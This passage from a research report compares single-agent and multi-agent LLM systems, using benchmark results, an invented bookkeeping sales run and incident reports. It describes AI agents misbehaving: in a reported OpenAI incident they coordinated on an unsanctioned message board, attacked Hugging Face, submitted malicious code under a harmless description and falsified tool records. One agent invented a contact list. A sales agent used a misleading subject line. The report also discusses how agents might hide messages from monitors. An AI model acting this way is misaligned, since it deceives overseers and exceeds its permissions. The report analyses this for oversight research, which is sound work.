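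The position of the ceiling is uncertain too. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the ceiling was no longer statistically significant (its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call the ceiling their most robust finding because the single agent's score remained a significant predictor in its own right. But that result shows only that every structure tends to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which would be true even if there were no ceiling.

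The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. Within the six benchmarks, the full version picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases. It did worse when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus, wrongly predicting for each that hybrid teams would do best. The broader pattern still held, in that GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three alone, gained least from the best team (from 45% to 48%), while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

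### How errors add up

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams fail 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent. That would be impossible on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent failed 47.8% of the tasks.

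Task-level amplification is the ratio of failed tasks. For independent teams on SWE-bench Verified it is

(1 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.522) = 0.556 / 0.478 = 1.16

so these teams failed 16% more tasks than the single agent. For centralized teams the ratio is 1.03. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for task-level amplification, but the same formula gives 1.92 for independent teams in PlanCraft and 0.57 for centralized teams on the finance questions, where teams prevented many failures.

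The trace-level figures are still useful for ranking the structures. Independent teams rank worst, and teams in which agents check each other's work or an orchestrator checks it do better, with hybrid teams at 5.1 and decentralized teams at 7.8. A breakdown by type of error fits this ranking. Context omission, where an agent fails to use an established fact it needs, occurred at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, about the same as for single agents, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. The bakery's lost request is an error of this kind, though an orchestrator can restore a missing fact only if some agent has reported it. However, misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

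Simple arithmetic shows why checking matters so much. Suppose six agents each make a mistake in 5% of runs, and any one mistake spoils the result. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

or about one run in four, although every agent is right 95% of the time. Now suppose a checker examines each agent's output and catches three quarters of the mistakes, which the system then corrects. The remaining error rate per agent is 1.25%, and the chance that a mistake gets through is

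1 − 0.9875⁶ = 0.07

Both results assume that the mistakes are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. But agents that run on the same model often share weaknesses. The share of runs that go wrong could range from 5%, if all six agents always made their mistakes in the same runs, to 30%, if no two ever did. Correlation matters more for the checker, because a checker that shares the agents' weaknesses will miss the mistakes those weaknesses cause. In the single-author preprint *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) claims to prove limits on the remaining error that allow for such correlation.

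In the invented client acquisition run, three agents handle each company before it gets a message. If each agent makes a mistake 5% of the time, about 285 of the 2,000 messages (14%) would contain or result from a mistake. With the checker, about 74 would.

### Why a summary can't beat its source

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect losses from dividing the work. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that the agents of a team pass on. The agents write *M* on the basis of *C*, so a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

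*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem means a summary can't hold more information about the answer than its source does. For Corin Bakery, *Y* is whether the firm may send a sales message, *C* includes the contact page and *M* is the row in the table. A reader can determine *Y* from the page but not from the row.

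The same holds for mistakes. If *P*ₑ is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve with the given information, then

*P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*)

An agent that has *C* can write the message *M* itself and then do whatever the receiving agent would have done with it. It can therefore always match the team, and it may do better by using information in *C* that *M* leaves out.

This guarantee applies to an ideal agent that uses everything in its context perfectly. Real models overlook things, especially in long or confusing inputs. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing *C* with a degraded version, *C̃*. The theorem guarantees that *C* is at least as informative as *M*, but not that *C̃* is. A team whose agents each read a short, clean piece of the material can then outperform a single agent that misses things when it reads all of it.

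The argument has two other limits. First, it covers information but not effort, and a good summary can make an answer much easier to find without adding information. Second, it assumes that the single agent has all the evidence behind the team's messages. If three sub-agents read 60 web pages and a single agent has room for only 20, the team's messages can contain facts that the single agent never saw. This broader search may well explain part of the gain in Finance Agent.

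### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela also ran experiments using questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections. These questions require several linked facts, such as who founded the company that bought a certain manufacturer. The models had no tools and answered from what they had learned in training. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The main comparison was with a sequential team, in which a planner divides the question into steps, a series of agents works through them, and a final agent writes the answer. Four other teams each used a different method: splitting the question into parallel subtasks, taking on different roles, debating, or answering independently.

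The table gives the average accuracy over four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and both collections.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% (debate) |
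| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% (different roles) |

At 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average, though its lead over the best team is under one point at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The teams' advantage at 100 tokens is partly an artefact, because the limit is only a guideline for Gemini. At that limit, the sequential team on Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 300 thinking tokens by the software's own count, while the single agent used 84.

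The single agent didn't always win. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the debating team beat it by 3 to 10 points at every budget, but the team also used more tokens for thinking. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the debating agents used about 4,600 in total and the single agent used about 1,500, since it didn't have to use the full budget. When Tran and Kiela added an instruction to consider several interpretations before answering, the single agent's accuracy at that limit rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, close to the team's 47.0%.

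With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. On these questions, the team considered about twice as many people, places and organisations as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning of one of the team's agents but not in the team's final reply.

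To test the exception for degraded context, Tran and Kiela had Qwen3-30B reason about each MuSiQue question, then damaged its reasoning text before it answered. With 30% of the text replaced by random tokens, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. Hiding 70% of the words also put the team ahead, by about one point. But when the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead at every level. An agent that has read hundreds of company websites has a problem more like those irrelevant sentences than like missing or random text. The experiment also damaged the model's own reasoning and did not test a long input, so it gives only weak support for dividing work just because the material is long.

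### Paying for a better answer

Anthropic reported a much more favourable result in 2025. On its own internal research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic also reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which means a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

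The two results are compatible because Tran and Kiela tested which system makes better use of a fixed amount of thinking, while Anthropic tested which gives better answers when the team can use more. Anthropic itself attributes much of the team's advantage to the extra computation, as Tran and Kiela point out. Even a customer who wants the best possible answer and doesn't care where the improvement comes from should ask what a single agent would have achieved with four times the tokens. Anthropic's 90.2% figure doesn't measure that.

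However, a single agent can't always make good use of a larger budget. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested this on generating verified code, where a program comes with a proof that it does what it should. Using GPT-5, it compared giving more model calls to one copy of a system with starting a second, independent copy. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second copy became the better choice after about 22 calls. For a system that split the problem into sub-goals, giving more calls to the first copy remained better up to about 1,200. In this kind of work, decomposition lets a system make good use of a larger budget. The same may not be true of client acquisition, which has no equivalent of a proof to confirm that a sub-goal is complete.

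*Agensh* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in much larger teams on five long programming tasks, with six hours for every team. A single agent's code passed 19.3% of the tests on average, compared with 20.7% for 8 agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On one of the tasks, 1,024 agents reached 55.1%, compared with 33.9% for one agent. These results count against a general limit of three or four agents, although the first seven extra agents added only 1.4 points. They show that a large team finishes more work by a deadline, but not whether it uses tokens efficiently, because 128 agents can do far more computing in six hours than one can.

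Other large demonstrations lack any baseline. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which researchers assigned variants of a problem to groups of agents and passed insights from one group to another, but nobody attempted the same work with a single agent.

### A test with simulated customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the 45% rule in a setting much closer to the outreach agent's work. An agent had to help a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company while following the company's written policy. Another language model played the customer. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralized team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations, using six small and medium-sized models from the GPT-5,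 Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. They based the team's limit on output tokens on how many the single agent used.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In two of the combinations the single agent scored below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without any token limit, the team at best matched the single agent's score, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical token use. The team also made no measurable difference to the number of wrongful changes to the database, although reducing them was the main reason to have an adviser.

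The size of the loss probably reflects this team as much as teams in general. The orchestrator planned without the tool descriptions that the database agent had, and only about a quarter of the changes it ordered were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had committed in advance to fixing such a fault and rerunning the test. They built the fix but didn't repeat the full experiment, as they acknowledge. The choice of simulated customer also mattered. In the combination nearest to 45%, the team gained 10 points when the benchmark's usual model played the customer. The results varied too much between models and companies to show whether teams help less as the single agent gets better.

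Even so, a real firm could easily reproduce this fault. An orchestrator that has no information about what its sub-agents can do will give them instructions they can't carry out.

None of these controlled tests used the strongest models of autumn 2026, but Tran and Kiela found that the sequential team gained no advantage as models improved. Without a limit on thinking, a single Gemini 3 Pro agent scored 49.1% on MuSiQue, and a sequential team using the same model scored 48.9%. If the ceiling is real, better models should bring more everyday tasks above it, leaving teams useful mainly for work that is too hard or too large for one agent.

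### Dividing client acquisition

Client acquisition involves both kinds of work. The system can handle Dunmore Joinery and Corin Bakery at the same time because work on one doesn't depend on work on the other, like the separate lines of research in a finance question. But it has to find each company before qualifying it, and qualify it before writing to it, so these steps must happen in order, as in PlanCraft.

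This favours having one agent handle each company from the first search to the draft message, then start afresh with the next. That would also keep the bakery's request in the agent's context. The system could run many such agents in parallel. The poor scores of independent teams in the study by Kim and colleagues don't count against this arrangement, because those teams had to combine three uncoordinated attempts into one answer, whereas nobody needs to merge the work on Dunmore with the work on Corin.

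Market research is better suited to a team of agents. One could study the firm's existing clients, another job advertisements and a third trade surveys, and an orchestrator could compare their findings. The firm does this work once, so the extra tokens cost little, and a mistake in the profile would affect all 5,000 companies.

There is less reason to divide the other jobs. Keeping customer records resembles the tasks in WorkBench, where using a team made almost no difference. Answering Ana Reyes's questions about price resembles the conversations that Yang and Shi studied, so a single agent with the price list and the firm's rules is the safer choice until a team does better in a similar test.

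A checker is worth adding before each message goes out, provided it can read the company's web pages as well as the draft.

If the firm does use a team, it should be careful about saving money on the sub-agents. In a small test on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues built centralized teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, using models from three companies. For all three, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than teams with the roles reversed. Nearly all the mixed teams did clearly worse than a team of only strong models.

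The firm could afford a team. If a single agent used $0.20 worth of tokens per company, it would cost $1,000 for all 5,000, and a team using three times as many tokens would cost $3,000 of the $10,000 budget. The extra $2,000 is worth spending only if the team wins more clients, which the firm would struggle to find out. To reliably detect a rise in the reply rate from 5% to 7%, it would need about 2,200 companies in each group, more than it writes to in the whole quarter. Mistake rates are easier to compare. If 14% of one system's messages contained a mistake and 4% of the other's did, a person could expect to see the difference after checking a little over 100 messages from each.

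## Why does dividing a goal make the system harder to see through?

A person can estimate how often the system makes mistakes by checking 100 of the bookkeeping firm's sales messages. Finding out why it made them takes more work, especially when an orchestrator and six sub-agents each did part of the job. Six features of a divided system add to the difficulty. Researchers have mostly argued that these features have this effect rather than measured it, and a single agent would have some of the same problems. Division also helps anyone inspecting the work, because the agents have to write down their results for each other.

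### Readable briefs without a purpose

The outreach agent's brief sets a target of 2,000 messages and 100 replies. Anyone can understand it, but it leaves out the goal of ten new clients, so a reader can't tell what the replies are for. An auditor who compares the agent's results with its brief will find that it met its target. The auditor can't recognise that 40 of the replies were worthless without knowing the ultimate goal, which is only in the orchestrator's record.

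*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes this pattern in terms from economics, where a principal has an agent act for them and can't observe everything the agent does. Here the orchestrator is the principal. It observes the sub-agents' outputs but not the work behind them. The sub-agents work from their own local context, which doesn't include the overall purpose.

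This matters most when a harmful plan is divided into tasks that each look harmless. Suppose the orchestrator planned to find companies that had just lost their bookkeeper, work out which were behind with their accounts, and quote those companies a higher price. It would brief the prospecting agent to look for job advertisements, the qualification agent to check filing dates in the company register, and the outreach agent to use the attached price list. A reviewer could approve all three briefs without learning that the firm was overcharging companies in trouble.

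The argument is based on how these systems work, not on measurements, and it applies less to some designs than to others. For example, the templates in *AOrchestra* include the user's original question in each sub-agent's brief, so anyone who reads a brief also learns the overall purpose. The brief may still not explain why a particular sub-goal was chosen, such as 100 replies instead of 50 meetings.

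### Summaries leave out reasons

Ana Reyes of Dunmore Joinery agreed to talk after the outreach agent offered to take over the books until she found a bookkeeper. Its summary for the scheduling agent covered her interest, the price range and her preference for mornings, but left out that the offer was temporary. The salesperson could have arrived ready to sell a permanent service to someone who wanted two months of cover. Dunmore signed anyway, but if it hadn't, nobody could have learned why from the briefing note, because the temporary offer was recorded only in the outreach agent's correspondence.

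The data processing inequality implies that the scheduling agent can't recover the missing words from the summary. A receiving agent may also fill a gap with a guess. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney without specifying the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books business class from the wrong airport. Someone who later looks at the booking sees no sign that the airport and cabin class were guesses.

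No one appears to have measured how often the reasons for a decision are passed on when one agent hands work to another. The closest measurement is Tran and Kiela's count of correct answers that one agent in a team reached but the final reply left out.

### The structure appears only during the run

The designer of the client acquisition system could have documented the six agents, their tools and their roles. That document would not have included the four rates the orchestrator assumed, or the target of 100 replies it calculated from them. Nobody at the firm had reviewed that target, and the outreach agent chose the misleading subject line to reach it.

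*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the problem for hierarchical task network planning, where a program breaks a goal into smaller tasks by choosing among stored methods. The program should record which method it chose for each goal, which constraints it applied and the resulting order of work. A single agent can keep these records in one log. When several agents each divide their own part of the goal, the records often stay inside the individual agents, and a monitoring system can't detect an agent's decisions until work on them begins. In the invented run, the first outward sign that the orchestrator had overestimated the reply rate came after 1,000 messages.

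This is a problem for anyone who has to approve a system in advance, because conventional risk assessment starts from a full list of what the system will do. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can draw up that list for agents with a broad task, so assessors either refuse to approve the system or limit it to narrow procedures. Documentation is a related difficulty. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026, notes that even the documentation of ordinary software often falls behind the program. For agents, it would also have to cover a changing series of actions and delegated decisions.

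These are expert judgements, but they would be easy to test. A researcher could count how many of the delegations in a system's traces are described in its design document. A fixed pipeline should match its document far more closely than an orchestrator that creates sub-agents during the run.

### More activity than people can review

In the example run, the prospecting agent reads about a dozen pages for each of 5,000 companies, or about 60,000 pages. At one minute per page, a person would need 1,000 hours to read them, which is nearly two people's full-time work for the quarter. Reading the 2,000 outgoing messages at one minute each would take only 33 hours, so the owner could check what the system sent but not most of the evidence behind it.

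Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation. As the volume grows, reviewers start to trust the output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can all happen well before anything visibly goes wrong. Suppose the firm's owner had to approve every subject line. After 40 harmless ones, the owner might well approve "Question about your unpaid invoice" without thinking.

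Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and add that the person overseeing the agent is often also its user, with their own work to finish. They connect this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something fails. Their position paper draws on other people's research into automation and AI tools, which makes the fatigue plausible but doesn't show that reviewing seven agents is harder than reviewing one agent that does the same amount of work. But dividing a goal does tend to increase the amount of work, since teams took extra turns in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

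An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives a better idea of the scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents as separate attempts at a test of hacking skills, not as sub-agents of one orchestrator, and they found each other during the test. Although they weren't dividing a user's goal, the investigation shows what it takes to review the work of so many agents.

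Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's full report (2026), they had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

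The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, many of which managed nested sub-agents of their own. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for the investigators to read, so they had to rely on summaries and spot checks. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third summarised a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless description. Its summary didn't make clear the most important fact, that this was malicious and deceptive. One investigation can't show how often such errors happen, and the investigators say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI agents.

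### Records in many places

If the owner of Corin Bakery complains about the sales email, the firm has to combine several records to find out why it was sent, because no single record explains it. The page with the request not to send sales offers is in the prospecting agent's trace, and the decision to approve the bakery is in the qualification agent's. The search for a refusal may be in the customer database's access log, the email is in the mail system, and the brief with only five columns is in the orchestrator's trace.

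Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor even when one organisation controls every agent. It becomes more serious when agents share an account. If all six sub-agents use the owner's login for the customer database, the access log will show that the owner looked up the bakery. The records may also belong to different companies, because a single system can combine one company's model, another's orchestration software, third-party tools and sub-agents that other people run. Jenkins and colleagues observe that the person responsible for supervising the system may see only the final output, while somebody else holds the logs of the step that mattered.

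The records can also differ in detail. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* points out that each agent in a hierarchy monitors the work at its own level, so none sees all of it. In the example run, the orchestrator gets five weekly totals, which show that replies are on target, while the outreach agent's trace contains the subject lines it used. Someone has to read both to discover that the extra replies came from people asking about an invoice.

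The evidence for this mechanism is partly argument and partly documented experience. In the OpenAI incident, the transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. METR estimates that the investigators had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. That is enough to establish the main events, but a decisive step could be missing.

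### Effects that arise between agents

If two market-segment agents check the list of contacted companies at the same moment and then both write to Ana Reyes, each trace shows an agent that checked the list, didn't find her company and sent a reasonable message. Someone can see the mistake only by comparing the times in the two traces.

Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Better records of what each agent did don't solve this, because the harm comes from the combination of actions, not from a faulty step that the records could show.

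Their most striking example is a real case from mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them that there was no such list. A complete set of traces would show where the error began, so this isn't a pure case of diffuse causation. But o3's trace alone wouldn't explain why the error lasted four days, since that depended on the file and on how the other agents reacted to it.

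Models can also share errors, which no single trace reveals. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models (by a different Kim and colleagues), in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two agents both report that Dunmore has no accounts department, their agreement looks like independent confirmation, but they may have made the same mistake. The figure comes from models answering questions, not from agents working together, so it shows that shared errors are common but not how often they mislead a team.

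### What a single model already hides

A system with one agent is not transparent either. A language model produces text through calculations over a huge number of learned values, and nobody can simply read the reason for a sentence from those values. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This helps reviewers, but Reid and colleagues note that the written reasoning can differ from the strategy the model acts on. They still consider the chain of thought one of the best tools for monitoring agents, partly because some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing out certain steps.

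We can separate the two sources of opacity by asking whether a problem would remain if one agent did all the work in one continuous record. If that agent read Corin Bakery's request, wrote "no restrictions found" in its reasoning and sent the email, the failure would have nothing to do with division.

| | One agent with one record | What division adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user's goal is at the start of the record | Some briefs leave the goal out |
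| Reasons | Written reasoning may not match what led to an action | The next agent may get the conclusion without the reasoning |
| Structure | The agent improvises its steps in a single sequence | The orchestrator also improvises roles, targets and an order of work |
| Volume | One record, which may be very long | Several records that grow at the same time, plus the messages between agents |
| Location | Tools and outside services keep separate logs | Each sub-agent has its own trace, and another company may hold it |
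| Interaction | The agent and its surroundings affect each other | The agents also affect each other |

The single agent loses some of its advantage on a large job, because reasons can also disappear from its context when the software compresses its history. The stored trace might keep the original text, but a person would have to find it among 60,000 pages. Division matters most for purpose, structure and interaction. It contributes less to the problem of volume, which comes mainly from the size of the job.

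### The case for division as an aid to inspection

A single agent can keep its intermediate conclusions in its own working text, or never write them down. When another agent has to continue the work, the first must pass on its result in a form the second can use, and a person can usually read it too. The qualification agent returned Dunmore's row marked "qualified" and gave the unfilled job as its reason. The owner could check this reason in a minute by opening the advertisement.

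AI safety researchers proposed dividing work for this purpose before today's multi-agent products existed. One proposal, factored cognition, is to split a hard question into parts so small that someone who has only one part can answer and check it. A related idea, process supervision, is to judge each step of the work, either in addition to the final result or instead of it. For example, "Is Dunmore a good prospect?" becomes three questions: how many people work there, whether the staff page lists anyone in accounts, and whether the firm's database already contains a contract. Each has a short answer and a source to check it against. If the three answers are correct and settle the original question, the reviewer doesn't need to know how the model reached them.

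A fixed format for handoffs strengthens this case. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange results in named fields, partly because developers can then attach logging and checks to the handoff. In their travel example, an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask, whereas the same omission is easy to miss in a paragraph of prose. Reid and colleagues also compare agents with human organisations, which have long separated duties so that no one person can both start and approve an important action. In the client acquisition example, only the outreach agent writes to companies about the firm's service, so anyone investigating a misleading sales message knows where to start.

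These benefits depend on how the system divides the work. The three questions about Dunmore are small and have answers that a person can check. "Get 100 replies" is a much larger piece and leaves the agent free to choose its methods. Most sub-goals in the example run are similarly large. A fixed format also reveals only the omissions that someone anticipated. Corin Bakery's row looked complete because nobody had thought to include a field for contact restrictions.

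The case also depends on whether what an agent writes matches what it does. If it doesn't, readable messages could make the system seem more transparent than it is.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

A plan is one of the most useful things an agent can write for a reader because it describes the work in advance. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' plans deserve that trust.

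They gave three models tasks from four benchmarks. The model first chose one of four ways to plan, then wrote a plan. It could follow a fixed list of steps, revise the list after each step, divide the task into sub-goals for separate workers, or try several plans and pick the best result. An ordinary agent loop then carried out the task with the plan in its context, but did not have to follow it. A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions and counted the plan as preserved only if all the steps it could check occurred in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between.

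The table shows the percentage of runs that preserved the plan, averaged over three repetitions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

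On the first three benchmarks, most runs departed from the plan. (The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for these three, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Its text also gives 66% to 69% for WebArena, which doesn't match these figures.) The models preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. A client acquisition plan with one step for each of the six sub-agents would fall into the six-or-seven-step group.

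An agent can have a good reason to depart from its plan. If it finds a company's phone number on the first page it opens, it doesn't need to carry out the next three steps of its search. But someone who had read only the plan would still be wrong about what the agent did.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and Oota and colleagues measured agreement using kappa, a statistic where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The program therefore agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other, which wasn't much. This suggests that people can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan even when they have both the plan and the record of its actions.

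The study tests the case for division only indirectly, because it compares a plan with the actions of one generic agent loop and doesn't examine messages between sub-agents. Also, none of the three models was among the strongest of autumn 2026, and a stronger model might follow its plans more closely.

In another part of the experiment, software enforced the plan. Once the model had chosen a way to plan, the software passed the task to a program built for that kind of plan. For plans with sub-goals, an orchestrator assigned each sub-goal to a worker and combined the results, similar to the system in the example run. Oota and colleagues didn't score these runs for plan order, because the program's record of assignments guaranteed it. With DeepSeek-V4, this arrangement completed 84% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48% when the plan was only text in the model's context. On software repairs,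 it completed 44%, compared with 36% for the text-only plan.

These results support dividing a goal, provided that code controls the order of the work. Readers can then rely on the plan to see what happens when, but not how much gets done. On ALFWorld, the three models completed 79% to 85% of the parts in their divided plans within the limits on time and steps, but finished the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

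A plan that looks good is also a poor predictor of success. Another language model rated the ALFWorld plans written by two of the models, and the correlation between its ratings and success on individual tasks never exceeded 0.181. If human reviewers are no better at judging plans, the bookkeeping firm's owner could approve a sensible-looking plan and still know little about its likely result. The plan also wouldn't include the invoice subject line, because the outreach agent chose it long after the orchestrator made the plan.

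### Messages outside the designed handoffs

Messages between agents can help an investigator even when nobody planned for them. In the OpenAI incident, the investigators reconstructed much of what happened by tracing messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. This supports the case for division. But even though the messages were in words, they were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The traces weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were only small tests.

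Agents may not keep writing to each other in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues point out that agents use it now because models learn from human text, and that training for better performance could push them towards shorter, less readable messages. If training also penalises agents for what a monitor finds in their messages, it could teach them to hide that content. This argument concerns future models and is not a finding about current ones.

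The incident also shows that agents may communicate outside the handoffs a designer has planned. It doesn't show how likely the bookkeeping firm's sub-agents are to do the same, because they already have an approved way to exchange results, whereas the agents at OpenAI were supposed to have none and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Still, the agents at OpenAI divided work among themselves on the board without anyone there having set this up. One agent made itself a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues report that when the investigators sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with that coordinator, either directly or through other agents, and that was not in the instructions OpenAI had given them.

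## When the system fails, can anyone find the agent that caused it?

Knowing which kinds of failure to expect makes it easier to trace work back through several agents, as the investigators did at OpenAI. Researchers have therefore collected records of failed runs and sorted them by what went wrong.

### Common failures

Much of this research uses the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 modes. Frameworks, such as AutoGen or CrewAI, are ready-made kits for building multi-agent systems. The 14 modes fall into three groups.

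| Group | Where the fault lies | Some of its failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | The agents' roles and tasks | An agent disobeys its task specification or repeats a step |
| Inter-agent misalignment | The handoffs | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or doesn't ask about something unclear |
| Task verification | The check on the joint result | An agent checks the result incorrectly |

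Experts identified the failure modes by reading traces, and a language model then labelled the full collection. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports high agreement between the model's labels and those of human experts. Such agreement can take work to reach. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which presents another taxonomy, reports an initial kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between similar failures were unclear. In a later check, a second person reached a kappa of 0.61 to 0.79 with the original labels after practising on other cases.

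Finding one of these modes in a trace doesn't show that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to compare failed and successful runs of its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, while step repetition appeared in 71% and 59%. An agent that repeats a step may just be exploring, so removing every repetition might prevent few failures.

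A correct result can also hide a fault, so a developer who examines only failed runs will miss some faults. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) studied systems that learn their agents' roles and links from examples. In one case, a team tuned for legal questions got a science question right even though its agents made several mistakes in working together, because the underlying model could solve the problem anyway. Across six subjects, the correlation between accuracy and how well agents kept to their roles was close to zero, ranging from −0.10 to 0.11.

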